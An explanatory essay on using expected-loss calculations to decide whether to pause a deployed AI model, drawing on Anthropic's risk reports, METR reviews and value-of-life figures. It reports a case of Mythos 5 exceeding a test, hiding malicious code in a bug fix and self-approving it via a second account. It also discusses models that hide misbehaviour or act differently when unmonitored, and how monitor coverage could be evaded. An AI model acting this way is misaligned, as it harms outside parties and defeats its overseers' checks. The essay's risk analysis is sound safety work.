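# Putting numbers on catastrophic AI losses when deciding about a deployed model

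## The expected-loss rule and why catastrophic outcomes strain it

Engineers, insurers and health economists use expected loss to compare actions whose results are uncertain. They list the possible outcomes of each action, multiply the probability of each outcome by the loss it would bring, and add up the products. Under the expected-loss rule, the best action is the one with the smallest total. Companies that develop AI models, and the governments that regulate them, face similar choices. A developer may learn something worrying about a model that millions of people already use, and somebody then has to decide whether to leave it running, restrict it or switch it off.

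The rule is easiest to apply where failures happen often enough to count and cost sums that somebody has had to pay before. Catastrophes from AI models offer neither. (A catastrophe is an outcome whose loss exceeds a stated threshold of deaths, damage or lasting harm. In the example below the threshold is $1 billion.)

### The rule in an ordinary case

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, compare three systems for protecting a site against some load, such as high water. The systems cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million, and leave expected damage of €5.31 million, €0.84 million and €0.12 million respectively. Adding cost to expected damage gives €18.31 million, €15.84 million and €17.12 million, so the middle system is the best choice by this measure. The most expensive system would reduce expected damage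 by another €0.72 million, but it costs €2 million more than the middle one.

The general formula for such problems multiplies the probability of failure by the cost of failure, then adds the cost of the action itself. Under this formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion is exactly as bad as losing $1 million for certain. Many people would rather pay the certain million. To account for this, decision theorists keep the formula's structure but replace money with utility, a scale of how good or bad each outcome is for the person choosing.

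### The pause example

Suppose a developer has a model in public use, and new tests find evidence of misalignment, meaning that the model sometimes acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. The developer can keep the model running or pause it for four weeks. The pause costs $200 million, and we assume for now that it removes all the risk during those weeks. Keeping the model running costs nothing extra but leaves some probability *p* of a catastrophe with loss *L* during the same four weeks. If *p* is 0.002 for each four-week period, the risk over a year is about 2.6%.

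The example is invented, though companies do sometimes switch off models that customers are using. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic cut off all access to its two newest models late on Friday 12 June 2026. US export controls prompted the shutdown, which had nothing to do with misalignment. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July, a little under three weeks later.

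Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which is about $5.2 billion every four weeks. The assumed $200 million cost of a pause is roughly 4% of that. This estimate would be reasonable for pausing one model if most of its customers switched to the company's other models, but far too low for a company with only one product.

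Lost revenue is an imperfect measure of the losses from a pause. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the suspended models were expensive to run and that Anthropic was still subsidising their use, so the ban also saved it some money. Damage to its reputation, however, adds to its losses. A regulator would also count the users' losses, which a developer might leave out.

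### The break-even probability

Keeping the model has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Pausing has a certain loss of $200 million. The two are equal when

*p* = $200 million ÷ *L*

and this value of *p* is the break-even probability. If the developer thinks a catastrophe more likely than that, pausing has the lower expected loss. If less likely, keeping does.

The choice now depends on *L*. The table uses four values, which at $10 million a death correspond to 100 deaths, 10,000, a million and eight billion. The last two columns give the expected loss of keeping the model for two probabilities a developer might consider, with the better choice beside each.

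| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Break-even probability | Keeping, if *p* = 0.0001 | Keeping, if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 | $100,000: keep | $10 million: keep |
| $100 billion | 0.002 | $10 million: keep | $1 billion: pause |
| $10 trillion | 0.00002 (2 in 100,000) | $1 billion: pause | $100 billion: pause |
| $80 quadrillion | 0.0000000025 (2.5 in a billion) | $8 trillion: pause | $800 trillion: pause |

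Although the two probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, they lead to different choices in only one row. In the other three, the loss figure determines the choice whichever probability is used. If the loss is $1 billion, the developer should keep the model running unless the chance of catastrophe within four weeks is above one in five, and almost no safety evidence would raise the estimate that far. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, the developer should pause unless the chance is below one in 400 million. No test could show that a risk is that small, so a developer who accepts that loss figure would have to pause on almost any suspicion and would struggle to justify ever restarting the model.

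Mistakes about the other inputs matter much less than mistakes about the loss. If the pause cost $5.2 billion, every break-even probability would rise 26-fold. If it removed only half the risk, perhaps because some users moved to a rival's model with the same fault, the probabilities would double. But the loss figures differ by a factor of 80 million between the first row and the last.

Engineers seldom meet this problem. In the protection example, the cost of failure is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of a third of its mean, but Straub and colleagues calculate that learning its exact value would be worth only about €2,000 to the buyer, on a project costing millions. They also describe a choice that needs no loss figure, between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. The harm, exposure of the repository within a million years, is the same at each site, so on that criterion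 the analyst can look for the site with the lowest probability of exposure. But a developer deciding whether to pause has to compare a sum of money with a chance of disaster, which requires some rate of exchange between them.

### Randomness and ignorance

The letter *p* has so far stood for two kinds of uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates the difference with a coin. The result of a single toss is random, and studying the coin beforehand won't settle it. Someone may also not know whether the coin is fair, but could find out by tossing it many times. Risk analysts call the randomness "aleatory" uncertainty and the ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty. In flood protection, the next decade's highest water level is random, while the levee has a definite strength that engineers have not fully established.

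Whether an uncertainty counts as ignorance or randomness depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. By this definition, much of the uncertainty about a suspect AI model is epistemic, because its developer has a fixed piece of software and can test what it does in a given situation. The uncertainty about which situations a very large number of users will put it in over the next four weeks is closer to aleatory.

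The distinction makes no difference to a choice the developer must make now. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is either 0.0001 or 0.01, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. The average is 0.00505. Because expected loss is proportional to the probability, the developer should act as if the probability were known to be 0.00505. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $505 million for keeping the model and $200 million for pausing it, so the developer should pause.

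### What it is worth to find out

The distinction matters once the developer can investigate before choosing. The value of information is how much learning something first reduces expected loss. *Value of Information* (2017) defines perfect information as learning the quantity exactly, and notes that no real study of that quantity can be worth more than this.

Suppose an investigation would show for certain which of the two probabilities of the $100 billion loss is correct. There is a 50% chance that it is 0.0001, in which case the developer keeps the model running at an expected loss of $10 million. There is also a 50% chance that it is 0.01, in which case the developer pauses at a cost of $200 million. The expected loss with the investigation is the average of these, $105 million. Without it, the developer would pause and lose $200 million, so the information is worth $95 million.

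The same investigation is worth something only if its result could change the developer's choice, which with these two probabilities means losses between $20 billion and $2 trillion. For a loss of $1 billion, even the higher probability gives an expected loss of only $10 million, so the developer keeps the model running whatever the result. The developer always pauses when the loss is $10 trillion, because even the lower probability gives an expected loss of $1 billion. The investigation's value peaks at about $98 million, for a loss near $40 billion, where keeping the model running and pausing have almost equal expected costs before the investigation. Straub and colleagues find the same thing in their protection example, where learning the exact strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing because no plausible answer would make the buyer switch.

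These zeros depend on the choice of the two candidate probabilities. If the true probability might also be one in a million, then with a potential loss of $10 trillion, keeping the model could have an expected loss of $10 million, and an investigation that could reveal this would be worth paying for.

No test can reveal whether a catastrophe will happen, so it would also be a mistake to value an investigation as if it could. A developer who knew in advance whether disaster would strike in the next four weeks would pause only if it would, about one time in 200. At a $100 billion loss, that foresight would be worth $199 million, more than twice the value of knowing the true probability. In the protection example, foreseeing everything, including the load, is worth €2.3 million, while removing all the ignorance but leaving the randomness is worth €0.92 million. Straub and colleagues recommend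 reporting the smaller figure.

The $95 million figure also holds only if the answer arrives before the developer has to choose. An investigation that takes four weeks comes too late for this decision, though it can inform the next one. Until it finishes, the developer still has to decide using the average.

### When to rely on an imperfectly aligned model

Keeping a suspect model running also means continuing to let it make decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when this is rational for a person (the principal) who is unsure about both the values and the competence of an AI agent. They assume that the principal and the agent each have exact probabilities and utilities, and that each picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own figures.

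They start with a very strict standard, under which the principal must be willing to let the agent choose in every possible decision problem. An earlier theorem by Dorst and others shows that, if the two have the same values, this willingness is equivalent to "total trust". Total trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least that high, the principal comes to expect it too.

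Their own theorem covers agents whose values may differ from the principal's. The principal can rationally delegate every problem if and only if the agent strictly prefers one act to another whenever she would too after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Delegating every problem also requires that, if the agent thinks one event is more likely than a second, she would think it at least as likely after learning the agent's beliefs and values. The theorem requires the agent to be certain of its own beliefs and values, and an extended version of the same paper (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists three more conditions. The first is that any two acts can be combined into a new one that follows the first act in some states of the world and the second in the rest. The second is that an agent that is indifferent between two acts might choose either. The third is that there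 are two guaranteed outcomes, one of which the principal prefers to the other.

The proof relies mainly on the splicing condition. If the principal and agent disagree about two acts in even one kind of situation, the condition lets us build a decision problem in which the acts differ only in that situation. The agent then picks the wrong act, so the principal does worse by delegating and no longer wants to delegate every problem.

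A developer who has just found evidence of misalignment plainly fails this standard. That alone doesn't mean the developer should pause, because no real model faces every possible problem. For a limited range of problems, Herrmann and colleagues replace the strict standard with a comparison of expected values, under which letting a misaligned agent decide can be better or worse than deciding oneself. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance, so opening it is worth 2 to her on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but his payoff is either hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, with even odds. Alice's expected payoff is about 1.92 if she lets Bob decide, slightly less than if she decides herself. If Bob shared her values, his extra knowledge would raise it to 2.33.

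A second example isolates reach, the paper's term for the range of problems an agent can access. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. If a box is drawn at random from those in reach, Alice averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through Bob, so she would delegate to him even if he charged a fee of 1. The paper adds that greater reach can also make things much worse, which is what matters for a deployed model. If Bob also has access to a sixth box with a certain loss of 100, and his values lead him to open it, Alice's average through him drops to about −15.

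The paper concedes that real AI models do not neatly maximise expected utility. It argues that if broad delegation demands near-perfect alignment even from transparent, rational agents, opaque ones can only be harder to trust. This argument from analogy is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The permissive result is more useful for the pause example. It supports a middle course in which the developer withdraws the model only from tasks where its reach is dangerous. To choose those tasks, the developer would still have to estimate how often the dangerous problems arise and how large the resulting losses would be. The extended version suggests learning from experience when to delegate, but grants that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

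The method is simple, but its inputs are hard to establish. There is no agreed figure for the loss, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Nobody has measured the probability either, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, and laboratory tests can show how a model behaves but not how often that behaviour would end in disaster. Very unlikely outcomes can also dominate the sum. A 1% chance of a $1 billion accident adds $10 million to the expected loss of keeping the model. A one-in-ten-million chance of an $80 quadrillion catastrophe adds $8 billion, 800 times as much, even though that probability is a guess.

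## How developers state the expected harm of their deployed models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the company's models as of 15 July, treats misalignment as a quantity of expected harm and divides it into smaller quantities that are meant to be easier to judge. Anthropic rates these in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so readers can follow the structure of the calculation but cannot work out the total expected harm.

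### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic defines misalignment for a single computation, meaning what a model does internally in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's description of how its models should behave). Hidden scheming therefore counts even when the output looks harmless, but honest mistakes do not.

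The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from such computations, minus what the safeguards prevent. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. "Catastrophic" has no threshold in deaths or dollars. A footnote in Anthropic's previous report, the February 2026 *Risk Report*, explains the word as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic handles the legal definitions in separate documents.

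The August report first separates engineered from natural misalignment. Misalignment is engineered if a person or another AI model deliberately caused it, for example by poisoning the training data, and natural if nobody intended it. Anthropic then divides the natural kind according to whether the harm would come about through one of eight pathways it has listed. That gives three terms:

total risk = engineered + natural, outside the listed pathways + natural, through the listed pathways

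Anthropic argues briefly that the first two are small, and most of the analysis goes into the third, which it calls covered risk. This has three parts of its own:

covered risk = known + unknown severe pervasive + unknown severe context-dependent

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists in that form and to that degree. It is severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

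The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the triggering context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave through most of its real use and still count as context-dependent. I think the objection is a good one, because the label reflects how hard the fault is to find but gives very little indication of how much damage it could do.

Finally, Anthropic writes each part of the covered risk as a product of three factors:

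risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

Here *P* is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity. It holds whatever the numbers are, but it is only useful if somebody can estimate the factors.

### One set of words, two answers

These are Anthropic's ratings for the covered risk.

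| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Suppose two readers apply the ratings to the pause example, where pausing a model for four weeks costs $200 million. Assume that only one catastrophe is possible, with a loss of $100 billion, and that "expected harm" means the chance that the model causes it within those four weeks if no safeguard intervenes. Both readers use 0.1 for the missing rating and differ only in how they interpret the words.

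| Anthropic's wording | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from known misalignment is "low" | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is "low" | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| "Likely to be mitigated": fraction left over | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Somewhat likely to be mitigated": fraction left over | 0.3 | 0.4 |
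| **Chance of catastrophe** | **0.00023** | **0.032** |
| **Expected loss of keeping the model** | **$23 million** | **$3.2 billion** |

The first reader's total is (0.001 × 0.1) + (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3) + (0.001 × 0.1), or about 1 in 4,300. The second reader's total, calculated the same way, is about 1 in 31. The break-even probability for a $100 billion loss is 0.002, or 1 in 500, so the first reader keeps the model running and the second pauses it. Their totals differ by a factor of about 140, although their readings of any one phrase differ by at most a factor of 50.

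The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10% and "likely" as 66–100%. Both readers' interpretations fall within those ranges, so neither has misread the words.

Real readers differ at least as much in how they interpret verbal probabilities. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed in 1951 to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. When he asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

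Readers can misread probability words even when a published scale defines them. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities these words conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when the volunteers could consult its definitions. They were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

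Ordinary verbal scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%. A developer facing a possible $100 billion loss should keep the model running if the probability is 0.01% and pause it if the probability is 1%, but the same phrase describes both.

### The assumption behind most of the ratings

Multiplying the ratings also hides how much they depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine, unnoticed, the checks that Anthropic relies on. Most of the later claims depend on this one. If a model can hide misbehaviour, finding none is much weaker evidence that there is little to find, and the monitoring meant to limit the harm may fail as well. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would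 fail if this one did.

Four arguments support the rating of "very unlikely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. On their own, two of them support only "somewhat unlikely" and the other two only "unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they could fail independently, but all four could fail together if the model is concealing something.

A small chance that the models have covert capabilities can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose the first reader's figures are right if the models lack these capabilities, and the second reader's are right if they have them. A 5% chance that the models have them raises the first reader's expected loss from $23 million to about $182 million. A 6% chance raises it to about $214 million, and the developer should pause. Almost all of that loss comes from the case in which the main assumption, that the models lack covert capabilities,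 is false.

### From "very low" to "low"

In summer 2025, Anthropic rated this category of risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The following February, Anthropic gave the same rating for Opus 4.6, a more capable model. In August, it raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, the most important of which happened during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.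 A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

When Anthropic wrote the report, it had not yet read the transcripts of these runs. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because it had become more uncertain. That was a sensible response to bad news, but raising the overall rating without revising the argument for the lower one doesn't fit the formula well. Uncertainty about a probability raises expected loss only if it raises the average probability, and in that case at least one of the factors should have gone up too.

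thezvi found another problem with the sum. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and that risk is part of the total. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so "very low" was never available for the whole, however strong the case about natural misalignment. With numbers, Anthropic would probably have noticed this at once.

The two ratings also measure slightly different things, because the February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings and the August one didn't. The August report also covers more capable models. The narrower definition should have lowered the estimate and the more capable models should have raised it, but a one-word change in the rating doesn't show how much each contributed.

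Anthropic uses the same labels just as loosely in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. In a correction dated 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Five days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so a risk can evidently grow without changing category.

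A rating can also be wrong because the developer doesn't know whether its safeguards are working. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered the filters had not been running on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the fault involved roughly 50,000 people and also switched off the log of suspicious exchanges. A later search of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse. Anthropic still retrospectively raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

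### What METR's reviewers concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

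The record of those weeks is evidence mostly about whether the risk of catastrophe is high. For a $100 billion loss, the break-even chance of catastrophe is 0.002 per four-week period. If the chance is the same in every period, a developer would need about 115 years without a catastrophe to rule out a higher one with 95% confidence. A few quiet weeks are better evidence about smaller incidents, which should be more frequent. The absence of those incidents is evidence about catastrophic risk only to the extent that smaller failures would come first.

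METR was less satisfied with what Anthropic wrote in February about automated research, the danger that AI models will speed up technical progress more than society can cope with. Anthropic had also rated this risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This criticism leaves open whether the rating was correct.

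By the August report, the rating for automated research was "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with that rating. But the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI's own contribution. Because the threshold is a number, METR could disagree with Anthropic about whether the models had reached it, which is harder to do usefully with a rating like "low".

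Reviewers also depend on what the company lets them see. For the November review, Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive internal data. About two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but they are unlikely to discover that someone forgot to switch on a filter.

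### Should the ratings be numbers?

The usual argument for using words instead of numbers is that numbers would give a false impression of precision. Nobody has measured the probability that a model has undetected misalignment, but a published figure of 0.1% would look like a measurement, and readers would repeat it without the caveats. Staff may also disagree on a figure. Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood.

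This is a good argument against giving a single precise number, but a weaker one for saying only "low". If the staff's estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, the company could publish that range, and readers would learn how much the staff disagree. Anthropic also needed some idea of how low the risks were when it judged in February that its development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test, partly because the risks were low.

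Readers can check a numerical estimate in ways they can't check a verbal one. They can see whether the parts add up to the total and whether new evidence moved the estimate in the right direction, even though nobody will ever confirm a one-in-4,300 chance of catastrophe by counting catastrophes. Some of the factors also rest on things Anthropic already measures.

Anthropic argues that safeguards are likely to prevent the harm, partly because a misaligned model would have to make many harmful attempts and monitoring would catch at least one. Its more thorough monitor examines 25% of the potentially consequential actions by its staff's most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the monitor recognised every harmful attempt it examined, the chance of catching at least one would be 94% for ten attempts by those coding agents, but only 18%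 for a hundred attempts in the other traffic.

Both figures are too optimistic if the model can predict where it isn't being monitored, which Anthropic admits is possible in principle. A second filter, which removes false alarms before human review, also discards some true ones. And detection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act in time. Still, such a calculation shows which safeguard to improve, unlike the phrase "likely to be mitigated". Scenario models of AI misuse extend the method to a chain of events, with a numerical estimate for each step.

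A company reluctant to publish point estimates could at least define the words it uses to rate risk. thezvi complains that Anthropic's "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, so the final rating is largely a matter of impression. A probability range for each word would fix much of this, provided the ranges were fine enough to separate one in a hundred from one in a million. The ratings would still be guesses, but readers would know what range Anthropic meant by each one.

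### Other developers and the European code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their safety policies around what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and ties safeguards to each. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI therefore states the size of the loss but not its probability, whereas Anthropic rates the expected harm without stating a size. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company reports whether its models have reached these levels.

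A capability threshold is easier to test than an expected loss, because the developer can run the model on relevant tasks and record the score. Developers can use the threshold to decide when to add safeguards. But two models above the same threshold may differ greatly in how likely they are to cause harm, so a developer in the pause example can't use it to decide whether the risk that remains is worth $200 million.

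METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A joint assessment lets one evaluator apply the same standard to every company, which matters when each company defines "low" risk differently.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring an estimate of expected loss. Signing it is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers may choose the format of their estimates, which can be probability distributions, tables that pair a percentage range with a range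 of damage in euros, or purely verbal scores such as "moderate".

A developer can therefore satisfy this part of the code without publishing numbers that a regulator could multiply to calculate expected harm. A regulator also could not use a verbal score to enforce a probability cap, a fixed limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe. The table of percentages and euros would allow both, but to fill it in, the developer has to decide how many euros a catastrophe would cost.

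## Turning deaths, damage and lasting harm into one loss figure

Governments put a price on deaths whenever they decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. US agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life. The loss figures in the pause example use a rounded version, $10 million per death.

### What $10 million a death means

The value of a statistical life is the money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000 more pay. On average, one of them will die as a result, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects how each worker traded a modest sum against a modest risk, not a price that anyone put on their own life.

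Agencies can ask people what they would pay for a little more safety, or look at what people already pay for it. According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Neither method is very reliable. Workers may misjudge the danger, and people who take risky jobs may mind risk less than others do. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

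The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012, based on a review of recent studies. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, lists $14.2 million for 2025. So $10 million is now on the low side for Americans, but the difference hardly matters here. At $14.2 million, the break-even probability for a catastrophe with a million deaths falls from 2 in 100,000 to 1.4 in 100,000.

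The figure is also partly a policy choice. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, and dropped the idea in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

### From one death to eight billion

A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, and eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. The larger figure is about 700 times annual world output, which is a little over $110 trillion. Compensation would be impossible, both because the sum is too large and because nobody would survive to receive it.

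The $80 quadrillion figure still works as a multiplier on a small risk, because it is only a quick way of adding up eight billion tiny payments. The break-even probability for this loss is 2.5 in a billion. At $10 million a life, avoiding a risk that small is worth 2.5 cents to each person, which adds up to $200 million across eight billion people, the cost of the pause.

The method stops working as the risk grows. It values avoiding a 1% chance of death at $100,000 for each person, more than annual US GDP per person. Someone might pay that over several decades, since it protects the rest of their life. It values avoiding certain death at $10 million, which very few people have.

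Poorer countries reach that limit sooner. If the chance of extinction is 0.0001, each person's share is $1,000, which is many months' income for hundreds of millions of people. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level. If the value of a life fell in proportion, the total would be around $13 quadrillion and the break-even probability 1.5 in 100 million. Using the American figure for everyone is a defensible moral decision to count lives equally, but the result no longer measures what people would pay. A US regulator that counted only 330 million Americans would get $3.3 quadrillion and a break-even probability of 6 in 100 million, which is still too small a risk for any test to rule out.

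### How much a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the same $10 million to ask what share of its income a country should spend on preventing extinction by AI. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones grants that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

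In his model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety. Extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best split, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption:

*u′(c)* = −*δ′(x)* × *βV*

Here *u′(c)* is the benefit of a little more consumption, *δ(x)* is the extinction risk when the person spends *x* on safety, and *βV* is the present value of the life that remains after the danger. The term *δ′(x)* is the change in risk for each extra dollar. It is negative, hence the minus sign. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

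*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for *η* and 1% for the risk. Dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 a person gives about 180 for *v*. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least that share of GDP could be worthwhile.

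His full model gives much larger spending figures. In the baseline, the risk is 1% with no spending, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The increase from 1.8% comes from *η*, which is 0.275 here instead of 0.01. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the recommendation to 8.3%.

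Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, for example an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

In the model, spending is not worthwhile when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the length of the period in years, and the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1%, or to 0.6 if spending is instead a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

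Comparing costs with benefits casts doubt on the large recommendations. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 a person if income equals the $56,000 of consumption. It cuts each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption but counts only one of the ten years of spending. If all ten are counted, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and the 1.8% becomes a total for the decade, or 0.18% a year. The 8.1% average also counts only one year of spending.

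Heavy spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or safety is cheaper. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and his other baseline assumptions, the corrected formula gives a recommended spending level of about 8% of GDP a year.

Nobody has measured what safety spending achieves, either. Jones's baseline implies that the first 1% of a year's GDP, around $300 billion in the United States, would remove only 0.7% of the avoidable risk. Some precautions may remove risk far more cheaply, and could be worth buying even where the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. A $200 million pause that removed all of one AI model's risk for four weeks might be one of them.

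### Whether to count people not yet born

Shulman and Thornley argue that protecting people alive today is enough to justify much more government spending to reduce nuclear, pandemic and AI risks. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade. They expect their proposed measures, which include laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety, to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

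That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for a decade reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive. Both sums exceed the cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

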